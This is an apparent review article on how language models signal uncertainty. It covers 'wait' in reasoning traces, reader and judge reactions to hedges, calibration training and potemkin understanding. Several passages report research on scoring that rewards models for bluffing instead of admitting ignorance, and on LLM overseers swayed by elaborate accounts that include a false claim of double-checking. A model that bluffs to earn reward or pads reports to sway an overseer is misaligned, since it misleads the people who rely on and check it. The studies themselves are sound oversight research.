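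The training method matters even when the starting model is the same. After 400 steps, OLMo-3's developers had raised the rate to 1.58 times its starting level. Kou and colleagues' method, applied to the same base model for the same number of steps, lowered it to 0.81 times that level.

OLMo-3's use of the word also changed. Kou and colleagues compared three versions of the model on a problem they all solved, in traces of roughly similar length. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times, a version partway through training 16 times, and the final version 36 times. The base model used it to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final version also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates an already correct value.

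A higher rate of "wait" doesn't necessarily mean that the model finds a problem harder. Before this training, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 4.62 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 5.03 times on the much harder AIME 2024. Afterwards, the rates were 17.10 on GSM8K and 7.37 on AIME. These figures leave out responses that ran into the length limit, which probably removes many of the hardest AIME attempts. Even so, a reader who judged difficulty by how often the model wrote "wait" would now think that the school problems were harder for it.

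### Planting an error

Kou and colleagues predicted that "wait" would lose its meaning as it spread, much as the English phrase "going to" lost its sense of movement as it became a way to talk about the future. They expected "wait" to appear more often after correct steps without becoming a more reliable sign of a mistake.

To test the prediction, they did the following:

1. They took the beginning of a solution in which every step was correct.
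2. They made a copy and put one arithmetic error into it.
3. They had the model continue from both versions.
4. They checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

The first two columns of figures show how often it did. The last two are the likelihood ratios for an error, calculated from them.

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" with no error | Ratio if "wait" appears | Ratio if it does not |
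|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 2.9 | 0.35 |

The prediction was wrong. The word became more common after correct steps, but its use increased much more after errors. As a result, its appearance became slightly stronger evidence of a mistake, and its absence became much stronger evidence that there was none.

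Suppose one passage in ten contains an error like the planted ones. If a reader sees "wait", the chance of an error is 21% before reinforcement learning and 24% after it, so even after training about three in four of these hesitations are false alarms. If there is no "wait", the chance is 7% before training and 4% after it.

The model had learned to write "wait" from mid-training text. Even before this reinforcement learning, it used the word more than twice as often after an error as after a correct step. A model can therefore learn a word of doubt by imitating examples and still use it in roughly the right places.

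The test uses only planted arithmetic mistakes, which a model may find easier to notice than its own. A well-placed "wait" is also weak evidence of understanding, because a model could catch every arithmetic slip in a solution without being able to explain why the method works.

### How much the weight varies

Kou and colleagues also ran the test on OLMo-3 models that had been fine-tuned on traces before reinforcement learning. For these models, they report results for any word that signals a revision, including "hmm" and "actually" as well as "wait". They report the results as sensitivity and bias, from which readers can calculate the underlying rates.

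| Model | After an error | With no error | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, before reinforcement learning | 57% | 35% | 1.6 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 78% | 38% | 2.1 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, before reinforcement learning | 71% | 39% | 1.8 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, after reinforcement learning | 76% | 37% | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think, before reinforcement learning | 75% | 39% | 1.9 |
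| OLMo-3.1 32B Think, after reinforcement learning | 68% | 35% | 1.9 |

Kou and colleagues argue that the weight of such a word is specific to each version of a model and has to be measured separately for each one. But the weight varies little within this family. All six ratios lie between 1.6 and 2.1, so a reader who assumed 1.9 for every version would rarely be far off.

The case for measuring each model separately is stronger when the models come from different families. The Mistral model almost never writes "wait", so the word's absence doesn't indicate whether a step is right. Nobody ran the test on the small model that had learned "wait" from 512 traces, but its hesitations were probably almost useless as signs of error, since it had learned to start sentences of correct working with them. The test needs only a model's output, so anyone who can have the model continue a given piece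 of working can run it.

*Oops, Wait* compares s1.1-32B and R1-32B, two models that descend from Qwen2.5-32B and learned from traces by DeepSeek-R1. The first learned from about 1,000 examples and the second from about 800,000. In solutions that ended correctly, the researchers looked at each "wait" before the sharpest rise in the probability of the right answer.

s1.1-32B, the model trained on fewer examples, wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s as R1-32B. But a "wait" from R1-32B was about four times as likely to come shortly before the probability of the right answer rose by more than 80 percentage points. In attempts that ended with a wrong answer, R1-32B wrote "wait" more often than s1.1-32B. R1-32B's hesitation was therefore more concentrated in failed attempts, which makes it a more useful warning.

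A thousand examples seem to have been enough to teach the model to write "wait", but not when to write it. But the comparison covers only two models, and R1-32B also solved more problems, so its "wait" may have come before progress more often just because it made more progress.

### Copying the style of reasoning

Developers often fine-tune a smaller model on the reasoning traces of a larger one, a practice called distillation. If the smaller model mainly learns the larger one's style, signs of struggle in its own traces are weak evidence that it has the larger model's ability.

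Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested how much the style of reasoning traces helps models trained on them. They identified patterns of structure and wording in successful traces and wrote synthetic traces that reproduced them. Models trained on the synthetic traces did about as well as models trained on real ones. Performance improved even when the synthetic traces led to wrong answers.

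This shows that a model can benefit from examples with faulty reasoning, so a distilled model can express doubt and correct itself fluently without having learned sound reasoning. The style may still be useful, because learning to stop and reconsider may help a model use knowledge it already had, even if the reconsidering in the examples leads to a wrong answer.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) scores the answers and reasoning traces of small models separately. On one of its question-answering datasets, 32.7% of responses had a correct answer with an incorrect trace, and 2.5% had both correct. Of three datasets, one had the best answers after fine-tuning on incorrect traces, one after fine-tuning on correct traces, and one after fine-tuning without traces.

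Distilled models also seem to copy the length of a larger model's traces but not its tendency to write more on harder problems. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the length of models' traces with how long people take on the same problems. The larger models tended to write more where people needed more time, with a correlation of 0.64. The distilled models also wrote long traces, but the length matched human solving time much less closely, so a long, laboured trace from a distilled model is weaker evidence that the problem was hard.

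Other results suggest that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, changes more than wording. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* finds internal features linked to self-reflection and to checking calculations, and reports that distilled models contain reasoning features of their own. Researchers could use these features to push a model towards overthinking or more direct reasoning.

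The content of a trace also matters when a model uses it to answer a question. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut traces off at different points and had models answer from what remained. Answers became more accurate as the models received more of the trace, mainly because of its relevant content rather than its length or a generic reasoning style. This is compatible with Lippmann and Yang's result. Faulty examples may be enough to teach a model to write out its working, but the model still needs relevant working to answer a particular problem.

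### Whether the word itself prompts a revision

Kim and colleagues did not compare their inserted "Wait, is that correct?" with a neutral sentence, but Kou and colleagues included a neutral word in a similar test. They inserted either "Wait" or "Next" after a correct step and had a language model judge whether the continuation revised that step. The judge found revisions in 11.7% of the OLMo-3 base model's continuations after "Wait" and 5.0% of those after "Next". After reinforcement learning, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%.

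These results suggest that the word has some effect of its own, and that training strengthens this effect. But the judge found only about 27% of the revisions that human annotators found in a sample. A second measure, which looked for changed numbers, showed no effect, but most of the changes it flagged were false positives. Kou and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as inconclusive.

The judge's errors also matter for other research, because several studies of hesitation use language models to label it. In a sample of 60 sentences, weighted to represent each model's output, the judge's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% of sentences to 12.9% over OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, while the human annotators' labels showed them rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second language model's labels also showed a rise, so the choice of judge can determine whether revisions appear to become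 more or less common during training.

### How far the findings reach

Most of the evidence about where "wait" comes from is observational. Models that learned from traces differ from other models in their data and training methods, as well as in their use of the word. The transplant experiment shows that a few hundred traces are enough to teach a model to use it, but only for one small model. The finding that reinforcement learning then removes the word depends on the researchers' own method.

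The 18 runs without the word started from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral models. Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on English mathematics problems, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Training on other subjects may reward hesitation differently. A final answer in mathematics can be checked automatically, while an explanation of a disease or a contract often can't. The study covers only one word and its close relatives, so it doesn't show where a model learned to write "probably" or to say where an explanation fails.

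Much larger models could behave differently too. Kou and colleagues cite a report that self-verification emerged when reinforcement learning was applied directly to a trillion-parameter model. But the report gives no figure for how often that model wrote "wait" beforehand, so the training may have created the habit or only made it more frequent.

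## How readers and rewards shape hedging

When no program can check an explanation, a person or another language model has to judge it. If those judges give lower scores to explanations that express doubt, training on the scores will teach models to leave doubt out. Developers can also train models to match their hedging to how sure they are, but that only helps if readers take the hedges into account.

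### What readers do with a hedge

Readers respond strongly to wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers introduced with different phrases.

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

These percentages are all multiples of 4, so there were probably about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore reflect only four people's answers, but the overall pattern is clear.

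Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested what happens when hedges contain no information about which answers are wrong. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

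| Group | Agreed with the AI answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

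Because the hedges were random, hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones (a likelihood ratio of 1). The hedges still helped, because the system was wrong half the time and people who saw no hedges trusted it too much. The group without AI answers, nearly all of whom searched the internet, got about 74% right, about 24 percentage points more than they would have by accepting the system's answers. If the system had been right 95% of the time, searching instead of accepting its answers would have lowered accuracy by about 21 points.

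The benefit also extended to answers without hedges. In the first-person group, people got 75.7% of the questions right when the AI answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't, so the occasional hedge seems to have made them more careful with all the system's answers. They had drawn a conclusion about the system from a pattern of hedges that were random and reflected no real doubt.

In this experiment, participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), and their belief in its trustworthiness hardly changed. These results don't support the idea that people trust a system more when it admits doubt. Moderate doubt may have a different effect, since other researchers report that medium levels of expressed uncertainty increased users' trust.

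Microsoft's design guidance now includes "I'm not sure, but it seems…" as an example of such wording, citing this experiment. Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their own users. The arithmetic above shows one way this could happen, since a stock phrase that protects people from a poor system can also discourage them from relying on a good one.

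### The same doubt in different languages

How strongly readers take a hedge as a warning also depends on how often speakers of their language hedge. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Their prompts included ten sample answers, five expressing certainty and five expressing doubt.

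The models largely followed the habits of each language's speakers. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's answers used weak wording such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80% used strong wording such as "I'm certain", compared with 42% in English.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. With each question, they saw the opening words of a model's answer but not the answer itself, and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The table combines their choices with GPT-4o's error rates on the multiple-choice questions.

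| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product of the two rates | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The product estimates how often a reader would rely on a wrong answer when the wording is strong. It is highest in Japanese, where participants also relied more on weak and moderate wording than participants did in English. Presumably they expect polite speakers of Japanese to hedge, so they take little notice when a model does.

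Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedging in Japanese doesn't protect readers. This doesn't follow from the product, which leaves out how often answers are strongly worded. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's answers were strongly worded, so about 3.1% of all answers would be strongly worded, wrong and relied upon. The Japanese figure would be higher only if more than about 27% of answers were strongly worded. That share could be anywhere up to 41%, since 59% used weak wording. On the other hand, the product leaves out wrong answers that readers accept despite weak wording, and these are probably more common in Japanese.

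The hedges were weak predictors of errors. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and the Llama models' accuracy was about the same whether they sounded certain or not. This may be partly because the sample answers showed the models how to express doubt but not when to do so.

People tend to rely on a plain answer even more than on one with strong wording, so leaving out the hedges makes an answer sound confident to most readers.

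### Language models as readers

Organisations increasingly use one language model to check another's work, and the checking model, or overseer, often sees a written account of how the work was done. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) studied whether such accounts make the overseer too trusting. They used signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a judge distinguishes flawed work from sound work and how readily it rejects work of either kind.

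Let *H* be the share of flawed work that an overseer rejects, and *F* the share of sound work that it wrongly rejects. The theory defines sensitivity, *d*′, and the criterion, *c*, as

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means that the overseer separates the two kinds of work better. A lower *c* means that it rejects more readily.

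Five overseers checked restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the overseers could see a customer review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied the account that came with the recommendation, and whether a label showed which restaurant each review described. They wrote the accounts from templates instead of using real reasoning traces. The most elaborate version also included a statement that a requirement had been double-checked, even when the recommendation broke that requirement. The table gives the results for reviews without labels.

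| Account of the checking | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The accounts made overseers reject more sound work, while their sensitivity to flaws stayed about the same. A rejection therefore became weaker evidence of a flaw. If half of all recommendations are flawed, about 72% of those that overseers reject without seeing an account are flawed, compared with 63% of those they reject after seeing a detailed one.

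Most of this shift came from three open-weight models. Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate for sound work rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the overseer wrote that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant's name, that complaint disappeared, but the three open-weight models still rejected more sound work as the accounts grew more detailed.

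The finding about sensitivity is weaker than the one about the criterion. The overseers caught nearly every flaw in every condition, so the sensitivity measure, *d*′, depends heavily on a statistical correction for rates close to 100%, and the test could easily have missed a modest change. The overseers could also see the review, whereas people reading an explanation often have no independent evidence. An elaborate account might well mislead an overseer without that evidence.

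*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested manipulations meant to make language models more or less ready to give a certain judgement. The criterion shifted in all 14 comparisons where the models' judgements had room to change, while sensitivity shifted in only three of them.

Hedges that are unrelated to errors, as in the medical experiment, can make readers more cautious but can't indicate which answers to doubt. They may still help indirectly by prompting readers to search the internet, which can reveal wrong answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

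### Judges that mark hedges down

Developers also use language models to grade answers when they compare or train systems. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether hedges affect these grades. The grades evidently depended on wording as well as content, because every model tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against phrases that express certainty or uncertainty, and more strongly against those that express uncertainty.

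Judges from 2024 may not represent newer ones, and a bias in a judge doesn't show that the reward models used in training share it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. This is plausible, since people seem to prefer confident answers, but the paper asserts it without experimental evidence.

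A judge can be right to mark down a hedged answer, because needless doubt makes a correct answer less useful. But how informative a model's hedges are depends on whether the judge gives any credit for doubt about a wrong answer. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for a correct plain answer, 0.8 for a correct hedged answer, 0.2 for a wrong hedged answer and 0 for a wrong plain answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right then scores an average of 0.38 points if it hedges and 0.30 if it doesn't. Hedging scores higher on average whenever that chance is below 50%, so the model's hedges will be informative.

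Suppose the judge gives 0 for every wrong answer but still takes 0.2 off correct ones that contain a hedge. At the same 30% chance of being correct, a hedged answer scores 0.24 on average and a plain one 0.30. The plain answer scores higher however unsure the model is, so training on these scores will tend to remove hedges altogether.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Many tests score only correctness, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards bluffing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test takes off a point for each wrong answer, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so "I don't know" scores higher.

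Deducting points for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others. If correct answers earn one point and errors lose nothing, a model that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60, while one that guesses gets 12 of them right on average and scores 72. If each error loses a point, the first model still scores 60, but the second model's 28 errors reduce its score to 44.

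Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right should then answer only if

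*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% it is 3 points, although the paper gives it as 2.

This argument about incentives applies better to admitted failures than to hedges. If a grader checks only whether an answer contains the right date, "I don't know" is marked wrong, while "1932" and "probably 1932" score the same. Such grading discourages a model from admitting ignorance, but it neither penalizes hedges nor rewards the model for putting them in the right places.

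### Rewarding accurate confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how right-or-wrong rewards affect a model's stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

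After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model got 63% of these questions right. Its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get these three scores if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. The same was true on six other sets of questions, where the model got 53.9% right and its scores were 0.46, 0.46 and 0.50. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, though the base model's had been only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.54.

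To correct this, the researchers subtracted a penalty based on the model's stated confidence, *q*. Their reward is

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a true probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The average reward changes at a rate of 2(*p* − *q*) as *q* increases, so it rises while *q* is below *p*, falls once *q* is above *p*, and peaks when the two are equal. A model with a 30% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.09 if it reports 30% confidence and −0.27 if it reports 90%.

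Even with the penalty, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns an average reward of at most *p*², which is 0.09 for a 30% chance and 0.36 for a 60% chance. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence avoids the penalty but earns nothing.

Some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average. It would do better to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and earn 0.

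The table compares the results. The separate classifier is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, new sets | AUROC, new sets | Calibration error, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
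| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward made stated confidence more informative on both familiar and new questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the new questions, confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, but it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones about as reliably as on familiar questions.

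Damani and colleagues also write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but in their results this holds only for the new sets. On the training task, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, apparently because the model became more accurate while its confidence stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues used the same reward on Qwen3-8B and found that AUROC did not rise. The missing paragraphs may explain the difference. A model can learn to lower its confidence when the text it is given doesn't contain the answer, which is probably easier than judging whether it remembers a fact correctly. The reward favors good estimates of *p*, but the model still needs some basis for making them.

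### Training hedges to match a model's variation

The calibration reward teaches a model to state a number. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches it to choose a hedge. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, build the training data from the model's own answers:

1. They ask the model a factual question ten times.
2. For each answer, they calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. This is the model's confidence in that answer.
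3. They look up a hedge for that level of confidence. Between 0.55 and 0.70 it is "likely", for example, and between 0.80 and 0.90 it is "very likely".
4. Another language model works the hedge into the answer, or a program adds a sentence such as "It is very likely" at the end.
5. They fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

Suppose eight of the ten answers give 1932 as the year a bridge opened and two give 1935. Each 1932 answer agrees with seven of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.78, which becomes "quite likely". Each 1935 answer agrees with only one of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.11, which becomes "almost impossible". All ten answers go into the training data, so the model should keep giving each date about as often as before, but with a hedge that reflects how often it gives that date.

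The training doesn't use the correct date, so the model will learn to call a mistake "certain" if it makes that mistake consistently. The calibration reward does require the correct answers.

Eikema and colleagues trained three models on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. The table gives results for the largest, OLMo 2 13B, on new PopQA questions and on two other sets. Faithfulness is the cMFG score, which compares decisiveness with confidence across all confidence levels.

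| Version of the model | Faithfulness: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Trained, hedge within the answer | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

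The method improved faithfulness much more than simply asking the model to express uncertainty did, and the gain carried over to the other two question sets. These differ from PopQA in style and difficulty, but they also consist of short factual questions, and Eikema and colleagues call them "not strictly out-of-domain". Nobody has yet shown that the method works for long explanations.

The trained model's hedges seem to follow its confidence. Its score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model would get by calling every claim "about even". But it used a wide range of hedges, most of them far from the middle of the scale, and the same mix assigned at random would have scored only about 0.63.

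Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the original model, and by up to 6.9 points compared with the same model prompted to express uncertainty. The mix of sampled answers, grouped by meaning, changed little.

The greater problem is that the hedges are easy to misread. On PopQA, 34% of the answers with a hedge inside them used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible". One answer reads, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Here "unlikely" is supposed to mark the name as the model's best guess but a weak one. Most people would read the sentence as a denial, and they would read "impossible" as a confident denial. The accuracy test can't detect this misunderstanding, because it only checks whether the correct name appears somewhere in the answer.

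The model learned to use whichever hedges were in its training data, and the choice of words hardly affected its faithfulness. Faithfulness was 0.80 when the researchers replaced all nine hedges with others, such as "doubtful", "good chance" and "definite", and also when they switched between the two lists at random.

The hedges come entirely from training, but they can still be informative. If "very likely" still marks answers that the model would give 80% to 90% of the time, a reader can learn from one answer what they would otherwise have to find out by asking the same question many times. The phrase originally came from a lookup table, though, not from the model weighing the evidence. It indicates how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can be consistent without understanding the subject at all.

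### Adding hedges after the answer

Developers can also edit a model's answers without changing the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer will sound to readers, adjust that estimate using questions with known answers, and have a language model rewrite the answer to match the adjusted estimate.

The adjustment converts the original confidence, *μ*, into a new value,

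*μ*′ = *σ*(*w* × logit(*μ*) + *b*),

where logit(*μ*) is the logarithm of *μ*/(1 − *μ*), *σ* reverses that conversion, and *w* and *b* are numbers fitted to the model's past successes and failures. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1, for example, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.77 and 0.60 becomes 0.36. The method then searches a list of hedges for those that readers would take to mean about the same thing, and gives them to the rewriting model. It also takes into account how much readers disagree about a phrase, so it can distinguish between two hedges with the same average meaning.

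Across three sets of questions and five open models, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kind of data it was fitted to. But as long as *w* is positive, the adjustment doesn't change the order of the answers, so a wrong answer that the original estimate ranked above a right one stays above it. Similarly, relabelling the overconfident oceanographer's percentages made them easier to interpret but depended on her knowing which answers were weak.

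Yeh and colleagues can also base the estimate on token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers, which may be more informative than the wording of the original answer. A finished explanation could then contain a well-placed "I'm fairly sure" that the model explaining the subject never wrote, and readers couldn't tell that it had been added.

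## Do caveats and admissions of failure fall where understanding fails?

A model can state a claim with well-founded confidence and still be unable to apply it. Readers can't detect this from the hedges in its explanation, even if those hedges closely match the model's confidence. Someone has to ask the model new questions about the subject, then check whether the explanation had caveats where the model went wrong.

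### Right definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, but when asked, it recognised that they didn't. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

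Mancoridis and colleagues start from the reason exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and consistently. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and whenever they write one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. They call such a set of questions a keystone.

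Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if every human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but disagrees with it somewhere else. Such a model passes an exam that would show understanding in a person, because it misunderstands the concept in a way that people don't.

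In the main experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly. The models had to classify examples (such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme), generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

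The table shows how often some of the models failed. The first column of figures is the published rate for classification, and the second is the share of classifications that were actually wrong.

| Model | Classifying, published rate | Classifying, wrong | Generating, wrong | Editing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
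| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The two classification columns differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate. A model that guesses yes or no at random is wrong half the time, and doubling gives it a rate of 1. One critic objected that this makes the failures look bigger and the tables harder to read. The objection is fair for classification, since many readers will take 0.55 to mean that the models got most of the examples wrong. But the critic also wrongly halved the rates for generating and editing. According to the caption of the published table, the researchers doubled only the classification figures, so the 40% rates are ordinary error rates.

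A bigger weakness is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Students do memorise definitions they can't use, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who define a concept correctly fail the same tasks. Instead, they point to particular mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

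Some of the failures may also be disagreements over labels. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases each post showed. There is more room to disagree about whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy than about whether two words rhyme.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably fail less often. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among them, had the lowest error rate in classification but tied for the highest in editing, so this experiment does not clearly show that reasoning training closes the gap.

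### Whether the definitions carried a warning

Mancoridis and colleagues marked each definition as right or wrong but did not report whether it contained a hedge or a caveat. We therefore don't know whether the models gave any warning before they failed. The researchers have published their data, so somebody could check the definitions for both.

A useful caveat would have been about applying the definition, such as "I can describe slant rhyme, but I often misjudge whether two words have it". A hedge on the definition itself would have been misplaced, because the definition was correct. To write useful caveats reliably, a model would need some information about how well it uses the concept.

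A second experiment suggests that some models could get that information by rechecking their own work. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. With the doubling removed, models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, GPT-4o in 32% and OpenAI's o3-mini in under 2%. A contradiction shows that the model has made a mistake somewhere, so a developer could use it to trigger a caveat.

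But a model may also make its mistake when it checks a correct answer. In a related test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and then graded the answers. One of Claude's questions was about two people, one of whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. Claude correctly answered that they were third cousins, since their closest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents. When it graded this answer, it disagreed. A caveat based on that disagreement would have cast doubt on a correct answer.

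Across all the models, the grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases, which the researchers double and report as 0.62. They call this a lower bound because their test misses mistakes that a model makes in both answering and grading. That reasoning supports 31% as a minimum for how often something went wrong, but not 0.62 as a minimum error rate.

### How to check each kind of warning

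A general disclaimer is almost impossible to get wrong. If a model writes that its account of the tides "may contain errors", a single mistake confirms the disclaimer, but even a fully correct account wouldn't refute it.

A specific caveat can be checked and found false, but a true one doesn't necessarily mark a gap in the writer's understanding. The writer who objected that a single bulge would give one high tide a day, while most coasts have two, made a claim that anyone can check by watching the tide for a day. An oceanographer might write, "This leaves out the shape of the coastline, which matters a great deal in the Bay of Fundy." Her caveat is true, but it marks a limit of her explanation, since she could go on to explain why the tides there are so high and answer any follow-up question about them.

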